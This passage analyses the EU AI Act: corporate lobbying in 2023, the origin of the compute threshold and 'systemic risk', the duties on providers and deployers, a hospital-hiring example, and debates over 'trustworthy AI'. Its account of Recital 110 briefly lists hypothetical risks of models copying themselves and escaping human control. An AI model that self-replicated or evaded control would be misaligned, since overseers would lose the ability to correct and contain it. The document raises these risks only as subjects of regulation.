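The two groups agreed on who should be responsible and on which loophole to close, but they differed over testing. Brakel and Uuk wanted accredited auditors to test models on a range of benchmarks, including for dangerous capabilities, before release. AI Now and its co-authors thought that evaluation methods were still in dispute, and that a law endorsing narrow ones would produce "a superficial checkbox exercise". A regulator who had to choose tests quickly would struggle to satisfy both. Neither group argued that this disagreement was a reason to leave the models out of the Act.

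### How companies lobbied

Corporate Europe Observatory tried to measure lobbyists' access to legislators using the register of MEPs' meetings with lobbyists, which it obtained on 12 October 2023 through Parltrack, a service that collects parliamentary data. It counted meetings as being on AI if the title or a related field mentioned AI in any language, and used public information to classify the lobbyists. By this count, 277 of the 12,924 meetings registered for 2023 were on AI. Companies and trade associations had 185 of these, or two-thirds, up from 56% in 2019–2022. Civil society had about a tenth, down from 13%. Industry's share was larger at the Commission, where senior officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, including 84 with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

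These figures are good evidence of unequal access but weak evidence of influence. They leave out meetings that MEPs did not register, include meetings about any part of the Act, and do not separate rights groups from safety groups.

Lobbying meetings peaked at 67 in March 2023, while MEPs were discussing duties for general-purpose AI. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the lobbying appears to have worked, because Parliament then narrowed its plans from general-purpose AI as a whole to foundation models. Wang, looking at the same months, argues that MEPs withstood the pressure and wrote stricter rules. Both are partly right, because Parliament covered fewer systems but gave those systems heavier duties. The timing does not establish whether lobbying caused the narrowing, since some MEPs had objections of their own.

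The companies' papers are more informative than the number of meetings because readers can compare them with the final deal. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained several through freedom of information requests to the Swedish government. Microsoft asked legislators to drop the references to independent experts, while the US government suggested that the experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. Meta sent governments a 134-page table, laid out like the negotiators' own, with its preferred wording in the fourth column. Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed the duty to disclose copyrighted training data. In the December deal, negotiators kept a public summary of training content but left out Parliament's requirement to involve independent experts, which they might have done even without the companies' lobbying.

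### The dispute of November 2023

The negotiators held their first trilogue on 14 June, the day Parliament voted, and a second in July. The Spanish presidency's note for the fourth trilogue is dated 17 October. According to this note, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), foundation models were on the agenda for 24 October for political guidance, but not yet for agreement.

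Negotiators were considering tiers, with the top one for "very capable foundation models", whose abilities went beyond the state of the art and which people might not yet fully understand. Providers of these models would need a strategy for reducing risks, and outsiders would regularly vet the models. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, estimated that about ten companies would fall into this tier. Microsoft wanted the Act to cover only the most capable models and, according to Wang, suggested identifying them by the amount of computation. Google wanted negotiators to reject the tier, and compared it to regulating how a car is made instead of running crash tests.

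By Wang's account, France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models at a Council working party on 9 November. Parliament's negotiators left the talks. Later that month the three governments presented a joint paper supporting "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as Reuters reported in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Developers would have drawn up model cards, which give basic information about each model. They would have faced no sanctions at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023).

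The governments, quoted in TechInformed, argued that the risks "lie in the application of AI systems" and not in the technology. Slovenia's exemption had rested on much the same idea. Microsoft had also made this argument to the Commission in March 2023, as had OpenAI shortly before it released ChatGPT. AI Now and the Future of Life Institute considered this argument the central mistake, because a flaw in one model can spread to hundreds of applications whose makers cannot fix it.

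Critics reacted quickly, and on 28 November AI experts warned the German government in a letter that an Act without foundation models "would be regarded as a historic failure". Jascha Bareis quoted the letter in *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Bareis argued that codes without outside checks or penalties amounted to little more than a statement of lofty principles, and that they would shift costs from the largest AI companies to thousands of public agencies and smaller firms. Bareis treated security gaps and discriminatory bias as consequences of the same failure to regulate, and did not rank one above the other.

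Wang attributes the three governments' position to lobbying by two young European companies, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. The thesis tests three reasons why they might have succeeded where larger American companies had failed. The first is privileged access to their own governments. Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with members of the German government between June and November 2023, and Mistral's leaders appeared at events with President Macron. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had supported stronger regulation in office, was now a Mistral shareholder and campaigned against the rules. The second is a different message, which Wang rejects because both large and small companies warned that regulation would damage Europe's competitiveness. The third is greater credibility. Wang finds some support for this, but thinks governments trusted the two companies because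 they stood for European technology, not because they knew more about AI.

The timing fits, since both companies began lobbying in earnest around June and the governments objected in November, but the conclusion is too strong. France wanted its own AI industry and may have welcomed Mistral because it already agreed with the company. Wang also writes that there is very little record of large American companies lobbying national governments, but *Byte by byte*, which the thesis cites, documents several position papers that Google and Microsoft sent to governments during the trilogues. Wang misquotes that report's count of MEPs' meetings as well, giving 287 instead of 277. It is safer to conclude that the three governments and the two companies wanted the same thing, though it is unclear who persuaded whom.

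### The December deal and the word "systemic"

On 20 November the Commission tried to save the tiers by proposing, as a compromise, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for "high-impact" models. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the threshold applies to the total used to train a model. Negotiators discussed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26, according to Kutterer, and settled on 10^25. According to Wang, only GPT-4 exceeded that threshold at the time.

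The idea of a threshold came partly from researchers close to the AI safety community. Kutterer credits the "Center for AI Governance", apparently the Centre for the Governance of AI, with introducing the idea of using computation to decide which models to regulate. Kutterer also points to a prominent July 2023 paper that suggested 10^26 FLOP as an example of a level at which models might have dangerous capabilities. But Microsoft had also asked for a threshold, so the inclusion of one in the law does not prove that safety researchers persuaded lawmakers.

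"Systemic" has a more mixed origin. In the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, it refers to risks that the largest platforms must assess, such as disinformation and harm to elections. In July 2023, Brakel and Uuk asked for assessments of "systemic risks to society as a whole", including risks to democracy and the rule of law. They referred to both the Digital Services Act and a paper by the AI safety researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell on risks to entire societies. In October, negotiators still spoke of "very capable" models, but by late 2023 the presidency of the Council of the EU was using "systemic risk" to distinguish between models. In a note to the other governments, it mentioned open-source models that "do not pose a systemic risk" and proposed that a new AI Office supervise general-purpose models centrally.

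The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, after three days of talks. Kutterer analysed it from a draft leaked the day before. All providers of general-purpose models would have to document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk would also have to evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. Open-source developers would be exempt from most duties unless their models posed systemic risk. France, Germany and Italy had failed to keep out binding rules, but the deal kept codes of practice as a way for providers to show compliance.

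The deal was a setback for rights advocates compared with Parliament's text. Parliament's Article 28b would have made the provider of any foundation model address foreseeable risks to fundamental rights. Under the deal, only providers whose models exceeded the threshold, or whom the Commission designated, had to assess such risks, and only when the risks were specific to the most advanced models. Kutterer immediately pointed out that most of the problems OpenAI had reported for GPT-4, including bias and disinformation, had already appeared in smaller models. It was unclear whether these problems would count as systemic, even if they later spread through society.

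Kutterer thinks the shortage of time, the debate about existential risk and the resemblance to the Digital Services Act all probably contributed to this result. No negotiator's account confirms this, but the term "systemic risk" suited a compromise. People worried about elections and discrimination already knew it from that Act, and people worried about catastrophe could apply it to dangerous capabilities.

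### Allies, neighbours or rivals

The Future of Life Institute had not asked for the narrower deal, although the deal could look like a victory for AI safety at the expense of AI ethics. Brakel and Uuk wanted the same duties for all general-purpose AI and called it risky to divide the models into classes. Companies and governments pressed for narrower rules. The conflict between supporters and opponents of regulation explains the deal better than the split between the AI safety and AI ethics communities does.

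The dispute over high-risk systems, which ran alongside the one over models, supports the same conclusion. In late October, negotiators agreed in principle on "filters" that would let companies judge for themselves whether a system in a listed area was really high-risk. More than a hundred civil society organisations objected that a company could then "unilaterally decide" whether the law applied to it. Brakel and Uuk had already criticised Parliament's version of this rule as a potential conflict of interest, because the company profiting from a product would decide whether it was safe to sell. They asked for strong central enforcement if the rule remained.

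The groups mostly campaigned in parallel. The AI Now brief and the institute's papers made similar demands under separate names. Brakel and Uuk drew on work by the Ada Lovelace Institute and AlgorithmWatch, two organisations concerned with AI's effects on society, but did not cite the AI Now brief. The institute's backing for EDRi's statement is better evidence of cooperation, though supporting rules against discrimination did not require the institute to give up any of its own demands.

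Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in *Byte by byte* that the focus on existential risk had helped large technology companies gain access to politicians while "distracting from the harms AI is already causing". Critics of the pause letter had made the same complaint in the spring. None of the lobbying papers that the group describes supports it, because in them the companies argued about costs, copyright and independent experts, not extinction. The group also quoted The Future Society's warning about companies racing to build ever more dangerous models, so it objected more to how companies used talk of catastrophe than to the idea that advanced models could be dangerous.

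Public positions record what each community wanted but not what it would have given up to get it, which leaves a large gap in the evidence. Neither community had to decide what to give up in 2023, because the negotiators left much of the work of identifying systemic risks to a code of practice that nobody had begun to write.

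## What the AI Act requires for fundamental rights and for systemic risk

The AI Act sets out who has to look for which harm, though negotiators left much of the detail on systemic risk to a code of practice. The rules on fundamental rights mostly concern AI systems, meaning finished tools such as a program that ranks job applicants, while those on systemic risk concern the general-purpose models that companies build into such tools. One model can therefore come under both sets of rules, with a different company responsible for each.

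The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law intended to make the rules easier to apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the official text, changes several of the rules on rights but does not change the definition of systemic risk or Articles 51 to 55. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains both the old and the new wording.

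Under the Act, a provider develops a system or model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system in its work.

Under Article 1, the Act's purpose is to improve the EU's internal market and promote trustworthy AI, while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection. Systemic risk is not among these aims. The article refers to protection against "the harmful effects of AI systems" and mentions general-purpose models only in a list of subjects the Act covers. Nothing in Article 1 indicates that the Act also concerns weapons or loss of control, but this does not weaken the duties in later articles.

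### The rules for fundamental rights

Article 5 lists ten banned uses of AI, including two that legislators added in 2026 on sexual images of real people who have not consented and on child sexual abuse material. It bans using AI to infer emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans using AI to deduce a person's race, political opinions or sexual orientation from biometric data, or to predict from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime. Other bans are more limited. Social scoring is illegal only if it leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting. Police may use live facial recognition in public for certain purposes, such as finding a kidnapped person or preventing a terrorist attack, but normally need prior authorisation. Fines for breaking these bans reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide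 turnover, according to Eduverse's online copy of the law, *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*.

Annex III covers legal but high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. In most of these areas, an institution has power over an individual, such as someone sitting an exam, asking for a loan or claiming asylum. Critical infrastructure is the clearest exception, because a failure in the water or electricity supply mainly endangers people's safety.

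Article 6(3) of the final text keeps the "filters" that more than a hundred civil society organisations opposed in 2023. They let a provider decide that its system is not high-risk after all if, for example, the system performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system, and it cannot use the filters for a system that profiles people. As the organisations feared, the provider makes the first decision, but a national authority can overrule that decision and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

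Providers of high-risk systems have the heaviest duties. Under Article 9, they must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse. They must then take measures until the remaining risk is acceptable, and revise their estimates as they learn from the system's use. Before sale, they must test the system against metrics and thresholds that they set in advance. These duties cover only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. In most of the high-risk areas listed in Annex III, nobody outside the company has to check this work before sale. The European Union's amendment confirms that biometric systems are the only ones in the annex that currently involve outside assessment bodies.

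Article 10 deals with discrimination that comes from data. Data sets must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. Providers must examine them for biases that could harm people's health or rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and correct any they find. To find such a bias, a company may need to know people's ethnicity or religion, which EU data protection law normally forbids it to process. Providers of high-risk systems may use this information under strict conditions. In 2026, legislators added Article 4a, which gives the same permission to deployers and to providers of other systems and models. The article "does not create any obligation" for them to look for bias.

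Article 27 also requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A public hospital that uses AI to rank job applicants must therefore do an assessment, but a car maker that uses the same software need not. Deployers must describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups it is likely to affect, the specific harm those groups could suffer, how humans will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They send the results to the national market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale, but do not need its approval. The AI Office must supply a template questionnaire.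 Since the 2026 amendment, deployers can refer to an existing data protection assessment or copy relevant parts of it. This saves work, but may also encourage them to treat discrimination as just a privacy issue.

Article 77 lets public bodies that enforce fundamental rights law, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, obtain documents that companies have to keep under the Act. If the documents are not enough to show whether someone broke that law, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system. Under the amended article, they must also request the documents from that authority, which must respond without undue delay. The extra step could slow investigations, although these bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to question companies directly.

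### What counts as a systemic risk

The Act defines systemic risk in terms of high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard is relative, so a model that led the field in 2024 may no longer meet it in 2026, even if it is still as dangerous. It also concerns only what a model can do, not how people use it or whom it hurts.

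Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk has to meet several conditions at once:

- **It is a risk.** Elsewhere in Article 3, the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. An unlikely catastrophe can qualify, and so can a moderate harm that is very likely.
- **It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.** Read literally, this excludes any harm that weaker models cause as well, though scholars disagree about whether to read it literally.
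- **It has a significant impact on the EU market.** This is an odd test for a bioweapon or a rigged election. But the Act is partly a market law: its preamble, in Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI Act & UK AI Principles Navigator*, cites treaty articles on the internal market and on data protection as its legal basis.
- **The impact comes from the models' reach or from negative effects.** The effects can be on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They can be actual or reasonably foreseeable, so nobody has to wait for the harm to happen.
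- **It can spread at scale across the value chain.** The value chain runs from the model's developer through the companies that build on it to their customers. Both AI Now and the Future of Life Institute had used this kind of spread as an argument for regulating models in the first place.

Fundamental rights appear only in the fourth condition. Because that condition uses the word "or", an effect on rights is enough to meet it, without any danger to health or security. But a harm to rights must still meet the other conditions, and the one about capabilities is the hardest, because hiring software, for example, discriminated against people long before general-purpose models existed. By contrast, only the most advanced models may be able to help design a new pathogen.

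Recital 110 gives examples of systemic risk that both communities would recognise. Some concern major accidents, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves, and difficulty controlling models that do not follow human intentions. Others concern harmful bias and discrimination, disinformation and damage to privacy. Recitals help to interpret a law but cannot override its articles. Rights advocates can therefore cite Recital 110 as a sign that legislators thought discrimination could be a systemic risk, but a provider can reply that a particular bias is not specific to advanced models.

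### Which models qualify and what their providers must do

Article 53 contains the duties that negotiators agreed in December 2023. Providers of general-purpose models must draw up technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Only the last two duties apply to providers of open-source models, unless the model has systemic risk.

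These duties include little on bias. The documentation for the authorities must cover, "where applicable", any methods the provider used to detect identifiable biases in its data. The minimum list of information for companies that build on the model does not include bias, although these companies must receive enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act themselves.

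A general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Computation is only a proxy for capability, so the Commission can change the threshold and add other measures. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will cross it. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so they will often know before they cross it. Under Article 52, a provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it has to convince the Commission.

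The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII lists seven criteria: the number of parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training); the quality or size of the data; the computation used; the types of input and output; performance on benchmarks, including the model's autonomy and access to tools; reach in the EU market; and the number of registered end-users. The Commission must presume a high impact through reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. A fairly ordinary model can therefore be designated because it is widely used. None of the seven criteria concerns harm to fundamental rights or any other kind of harm.

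For models in this category, Article 55 adds the four further duties from the December deal. Providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report incidents, and ensure cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The risk assessment must cover the model's development as well as its sale and use. This is hard to reconcile with Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a model goes on the market. A provider that is about to sell a model probably has to assess the risks of having developed it, but the wording offers little protection against a dangerous model that a company never sells.

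| Rule | Who must act | When | About what harm | Main supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | Anyone who sells or uses a banned system | Always | Specific abuses, from social scoring to manipulation | National authorities |
| Articles 9 and 10 | Providers of high-risk systems | Before sale and throughout the system's life | Health, safety, fundamental rights | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems |
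| Article 27 | Public bodies and some private deployers | Before first use, with later updates | Harm to the groups likely to be affected | National authorities |
| Article 53 | Providers of all general-purpose models | From release, with later updates | No particular harm | AI Office |
| Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | During development, sale and use | Systemic risks at EU level | AI Office |

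According to Eduverse's summary, the maximum fine for breaking most of the high-risk rules is the same as for model providers. People affected by AI can complain to a market surveillance authority and demand an explanation of an individual decision based on an Annex III system, but the chapter on models gives them no rights. That makes some sense, since it would be hard to say who is personally affected by a model's ability to help build a weapon, but it leaves companies and the Commission to judge systemic risk.

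### Where the two sets of rules meet

Besides the definition of systemic risk, the Act's rules on fundamental rights and on systemic risk share the term "serious incident". Under Article 3(49), an AI system causes a serious incident if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Providers of models with systemic risk also have to report serious incidents. Illegal discrimination can therefore reach the AI Office as a serious incident even if the provider never treated it as a systemic risk.

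Contracts also link the rules. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies its model must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 amendment expressly includes AI models and makes a breach punishable by fines. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. These requirements partly address the complaint from 2023 that small firms would be responsible for defects in models they could not inspect.

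Supervision overlaps as well. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, through the AI Office. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office also has sole charge of AI systems built on a model from the same provider or another company in its group. Exceptions include AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and systems provided by police forces or banks. The office also has sole charge of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The office that supervises the most advanced models therefore also supervises some AI systems used in everyday decisions about jobs, schools and benefits.

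Otherwise the Act mostly keeps the two concerns apart, which resembles the compartmentalised coexistence that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found in research. This separation benefits both communities, because the bans and the high-risk rules apply however much computation a model used, and covering weapons or loss of control did not require removing a right from them. The two concerns compete for inclusion only when someone has to decide what counts as a systemic risk.

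### One model in a hospital

Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb puts the computation at about six operations per parameter for each token. Two of the six are for running the model on the token, and four are for working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. The total is then

6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP,

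which is 20% above the threshold. With the same number of parameters, the company would have stayed below it by training on fewer than about 8.3 trillion tokens. The design matters too. Some models use only part of their network for each token, and if this one used 40 billion of its 200 billion parameters at a time, the total would be only about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Assume that it uses all of them. The company has to notify the Commission, and Article 55 applies unless the Commission accepts that the model poses no systemic risk.

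A separate software firm builds the model into a recruitment product, which a public hospital buys and uses to rank applicants for nursing jobs. Under the Act, the model company is the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, the software firm is the provider of a high-risk system, and the hospital is the deployer. Annex III lists the selection of job applicants as a high-risk use. The firm could not use the filter to avoid this classification by calling the ranking a preparatory task, because a system that ranks people on their personal characteristics profiles them.

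Suppose the product tends to place qualified applicants with foreign surnames near the bottom. The software firm has the clearest duty to find this out. Discrimination in hiring is a foreseeable risk to fundamental rights, so Article 9 requires the firm to look for it, for example by changing only the surname on a set of CVs and comparing the ranks. Article 10 also requires the firm to check its data, but if it trained nothing itself, this covers only the data it uses for testing. The bias may have begun in the model company's 10 trillion tokens, but that company is not the provider of the high-risk system. The firm can use Article 25(4) to obtain information about those tokens, but the Act does not guarantee that it can inspect them.

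The hospital also has to look for the bias. Before it first uses the product, it must identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific harm they could suffer. Foreign-born nurses are an obvious group to consider. The hospital must also register its use of the product, assign competent staff to oversee it, and tell applicants that it is using AI. If it has reason to think the product endangers people's rights, it must stop using it and inform the software firm and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation and complain. An equality body can then request the documents and, if they are not enough, a test of the product. If the market surveillance authority finds that the product breaks the rules, it can give the firm up to 15 working days to correct or withdraw it.

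The model company's duty is much less certain. It must document any methods it used to detect bias, but Article 3(65) determines whether it must search for this one. The bias could spread to every recruitment product built on the model, and it clearly affects fundamental rights. But if smaller models rank applicants with foreign surnames just as unfairly, the company can argue that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. Kutterer noticed this problem in the draft of the December 2023 deal. The company would have a weaker case if the discrimination depended on something only advanced models can do, such as inferring an applicant's ethnicity from subtle features of a cover letter.

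Suppose next that the same model can find unknown security flaws in hospital networks and write programs to exploit them. The model company clearly has to act. If only the most advanced models can do this, the risk is specific to their capabilities. It also endangers public security and can spread through any product that gives users enough access. Recital 110 mentions offensive cyber capabilities, and every signatory of the Code of Practice's safety chapter must assess them as one of four risks. The company has to test for the capability, reduce the risk and protect the model from theft, under the AI Office's supervision.

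The software firm has to do little about the model's cyber capability. It must consider foreseeable misuse of its own product, which depends on the product's design. A product that only accepts CVs and returns a ranked list can hardly be used to write attack software. If recruiters can type free instructions to the model, the firm should consider what else they might ask for. The hospital's impact assessment covers harm to the people affected by its hiring, and Article 27 does not require the hospital to test whether the underlying model could attack a network.

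| | Biased ranking | Dangerous cyber capability |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | Must document its bias checks; must assess the bias only if it counts as a systemic risk | Must test for it, reduce the risk and protect the model |
| Software firm | Must look for it before sale and afterwards | Must consider it only as a foreseeable misuse of the product |
| Hospital | Must consider it before first use and monitor the product | No duty to look for it |
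| Supervisor | National market surveillance authority | AI Office |

These duties would shift if the hospital bought no recruitment product and instead had its staff paste CVs into a general chatbot. The hospital would then be giving the chatbot a new, high-risk purpose, and under Article 25 it would become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties of the software firm. The chatbot's maker would normally have to help, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. This exception keeps part of the disclaimer that both communities opposed in 2023, and it can leave the hospital, the organisation least able to examine the model, to meet those duties without the maker's help.

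If the model company instead sold the recruitment product itself, it would have to look for the bias under Article 9 and for the cyber capability under Article 55. The AI Office would supervise it for both, while the hospital would still answer to the national authority. The office would then have to decide how to divide its staff between work on ranked CVs and work on network attacks, and the Act contains no rule for this.

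## Whether one concept can cover both: the scholarly arguments

The AI Act contains no rule for weighing a biased hiring tool against a model that can break into hospital networks. Officials who want one have to look to the Act's two broad concepts, "trustworthy AI" and "systemic risk". Scholars object that machines cannot be trustworthy, that the Act confuses trustworthiness with acceptable risk, and that its definition of systemic risk leaves out harms to large numbers of people. Others see an advantage in loose concepts, because people can agree on a law without agreeing on the reasons for it.

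### Whether a machine can be trustworthy

Thomas Metzinger called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" in 2019, drawing on a distinction that many philosophers make between trust and reliance. Someone who climbs a ladder relies on it. If a rung breaks, the climber may feel betrayed by the manufacturer but hardly by the ladder, which has no goodwill or obligations. On this view, AI also lacks goodwill and obligations, so people can rely on it but not trust it.

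*Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (2022) warns that people who use the phrase may come to hold machines responsible, although machines cannot bear responsibility. Deroy (2023), in *The Ethics of Terminology*, challenges the legal, psychological and other reasons for keeping such terms in official documents. In the commentary that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces, Metzinger argues that good, robust AI lets an untrustworthy company or government behave unethically more effectively. Testing the AI alone would not show whether the company or government using it is trustworthy.

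The expert group's answer in the Guidelines was that trustworthiness extends to the people and processes around a system. The group advised on applying ethical principles in "socio-technical systems", meaning technology together with the people and organisations that use it. It also wrote, in a passage reproduced by The IT Law Wiki, that lawfulness, ethics and robustness are each necessary but not sufficient. A robust system that a government uses to break the law therefore fails the definition. But the group admitted in the same passage that the Guidelines do not explicitly deal with lawfulness, so developers got no help with one of the three components.

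*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* makes a similar case for the Act, presenting trustworthy AI as a system of governance that gives people grounds for trust. The maker of a high-risk system attaches a CE mark to show that the system meets the rules. People who cannot examine the system themselves can use the mark as a shortcut, and human regulators oversee the certification behind it. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* proposes treating trust in AI and trust between people as related but distinct notions, so that nobody has to attribute goodwill to a machine.

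*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) gives the term a more exact meaning. It starts from the philosopher Hawley's view that trusting people to do something means believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. An AI system's "trustworthiness profile" is a set of documented commitments, for instance on accuracy, fairness and explanations, that determine whether it works properly for its intended use. Its "trustworthiness level" measures how well it meets them at a given time.

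Ferrario's example is a system that sorts emergency patients into low and high priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds constraints to reduce unfairness between age groups, and changes how it explains its results. The provider insists it is still the same system, but some doctors no longer trust it. On Ferrario's account, the doctors' doubts are reasonable. Unless the provider planned for these changes from the start, the commitments have changed and the old certificate should not carry over. The Act similarly requires a provider to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification".

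This account defends the word but accepts much of Metzinger's premise. A machine cannot commit itself to anything, so the commitments are the provider's. The Act fits that interpretation because it places duties on providers, deployers and other people or organisations, never on machines. The legal text therefore gives little support to the worry that the phrase shifts responsibility to machines, though the worry may still apply to advertising.

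Ferrario's account is less useful for systemic risk because it depends on an intended use, and a general-purpose model has no single intended use. Ferrario applies the account only to high-risk systems and warns that generative AI needs more care. A provider could still commit to preventing certain outcomes, such as a model helping someone make a weapon, but somebody would first have to decide which outcomes to include. "Trustworthy" therefore has a much vaguer meaning for a general-purpose model than for hiring software built on it, where the meaning is fairly clear.

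Metzinger objected to the word "trustworthy" more than to the aim. In a 2021 interview with the German magazine Forschung & Lehre, he called the basic European idea "goldrichtig", or exactly right. He thought ethically trustworthy technology could give Europe an advantage over American and Chinese competitors, which is close to the market strategy he had mocked two years earlier.

### Acceptable risk and fundamental rights

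Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, leave open whether machines can be trustworthy but object to how the Commission used trustworthiness in its 2021 proposal for the Act. The Commission wanted high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements before sale, to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness". One of those requirements was that any remaining risk had to be acceptable. A system therefore counted as trustworthy once someone, usually the company that made it, had judged its risks acceptable. Both requirements remain in the final Act. The Commission's 2020 White Paper did not use the notion of acceptable risk, but the expert group had used it repeatedly in the Guidelines.

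Laux and colleagues acknowledge that trust and acceptable risk are connected. People who trust the institutions in charge of a risk tend to find the risk more acceptable, but researchers do not know which causes which. If trust leads to acceptance, people will accept AI only if they already trust the Act and the authorities behind it. If acceptance leads to trust, their experience of AI and their general attitude to it will matter more than a certificate. In either case, an expert's judgement before sale is not enough.

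Laux and colleagues describe trustworthiness as something organisations must maintain through repeated controls, communication and accountability. Even openness can increase public mistrust, as seemingly happened to scientists when Britain required annual reports to Parliament on the use of animals in laboratories. Groups that have suffered discrimination can also have good reasons to distrust a seal of approval that others accept. These points matter most in public services, the subject of their article, because people often cannot refuse to deal with a welfare office that uses AI.

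Part of this criticism goes too far, since providers must monitor high-risk systems after sale and reassess them when they change substantially. The final Act also improves on the 2021 proposal, which gave people affected by an AI system no defined role. They can now complain and, for many high-risk systems, demand an explanation. But they still have no say in whether a risk is acceptable. Even the fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 need not include the views of the groups likely to be harmed.

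The Act also applies methods from product-safety law to rights. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, describes the result as a hybrid of two legal traditions and points out that threats to life are easier to quantify than threats to rights or democracy. A lift manufacturer can count accidents and decide how many per million journeys to tolerate. But if a hiring program rejects a qualified woman because of her sex, quicker decisions for the other applicants do not make up for that wrong. The expert group had itself declared that nobody may balance human dignity against other goods, which is hard to reconcile with a search for an acceptable level of risk.

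Fundamental rights also play three roles in the Act at once. They are rules, because AI systems must comply with existing rights law. They are values that legislators appealed to when choosing which uses to call high-risk. And they are the things at risk that the Act is supposed to protect from AI.

These roles conflict. An engineer can estimate the chance that a dam will fail, and politicians can then decide whether to build it. Estimating a risk to rights already involves much of the political decision. For example, whether filming exam candidates harms their privacy depends partly on how much privacy should count against preventing cheating. The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list if it is at least as risky as the uses already there, but the Act provides no common scale for comparing an unfair exam grade with a wrongly rejected asylum claim. In *Foundations for Risk Assessment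 of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025), Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues likewise see a tension in treating rights as both "a safeguard and a vulnerable point".

They nevertheless think that people can assess risks to rights without turning rights into numbers. Courts already do something similar when they decide whether a restriction on a right is proportionate, for instance by asking whether a less intrusive measure would have worked. Ferrigno and colleagues propose that an assessor divide a broad use of AI, such as policing, into narrower ones, such as facial recognition or the evaluation of evidence. For each, the assessor would work out which legal obligations apply, which rights the system would promote or harm, and which rights should take priority if they conflict. New facts could overturn these conclusions.

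This is a good answer to the claim that rights and risk assessment are wholly incompatible. It is weaker for absolute rights, which cannot be balanced against other interests. It also requires a judicial skill that most software companies lack. Ferrigno and colleagues admit that companies, especially smaller ones, may be unprepared for such work, and they have not yet turned their framework into a formal model.

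Their method is also meant for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which they argue can be used for everything high-risk systems can and more. In principle, one assessment could then cover both fundamental rights and systemic risk, but the two require different kinds of work. Assessing a hiring tool is often hard because someone must decide how much each interest should count. If a model might help someone make a pathogen, hardly anyone disputes that the harm would be unacceptable, but it is difficult to estimate how likely that harm is.

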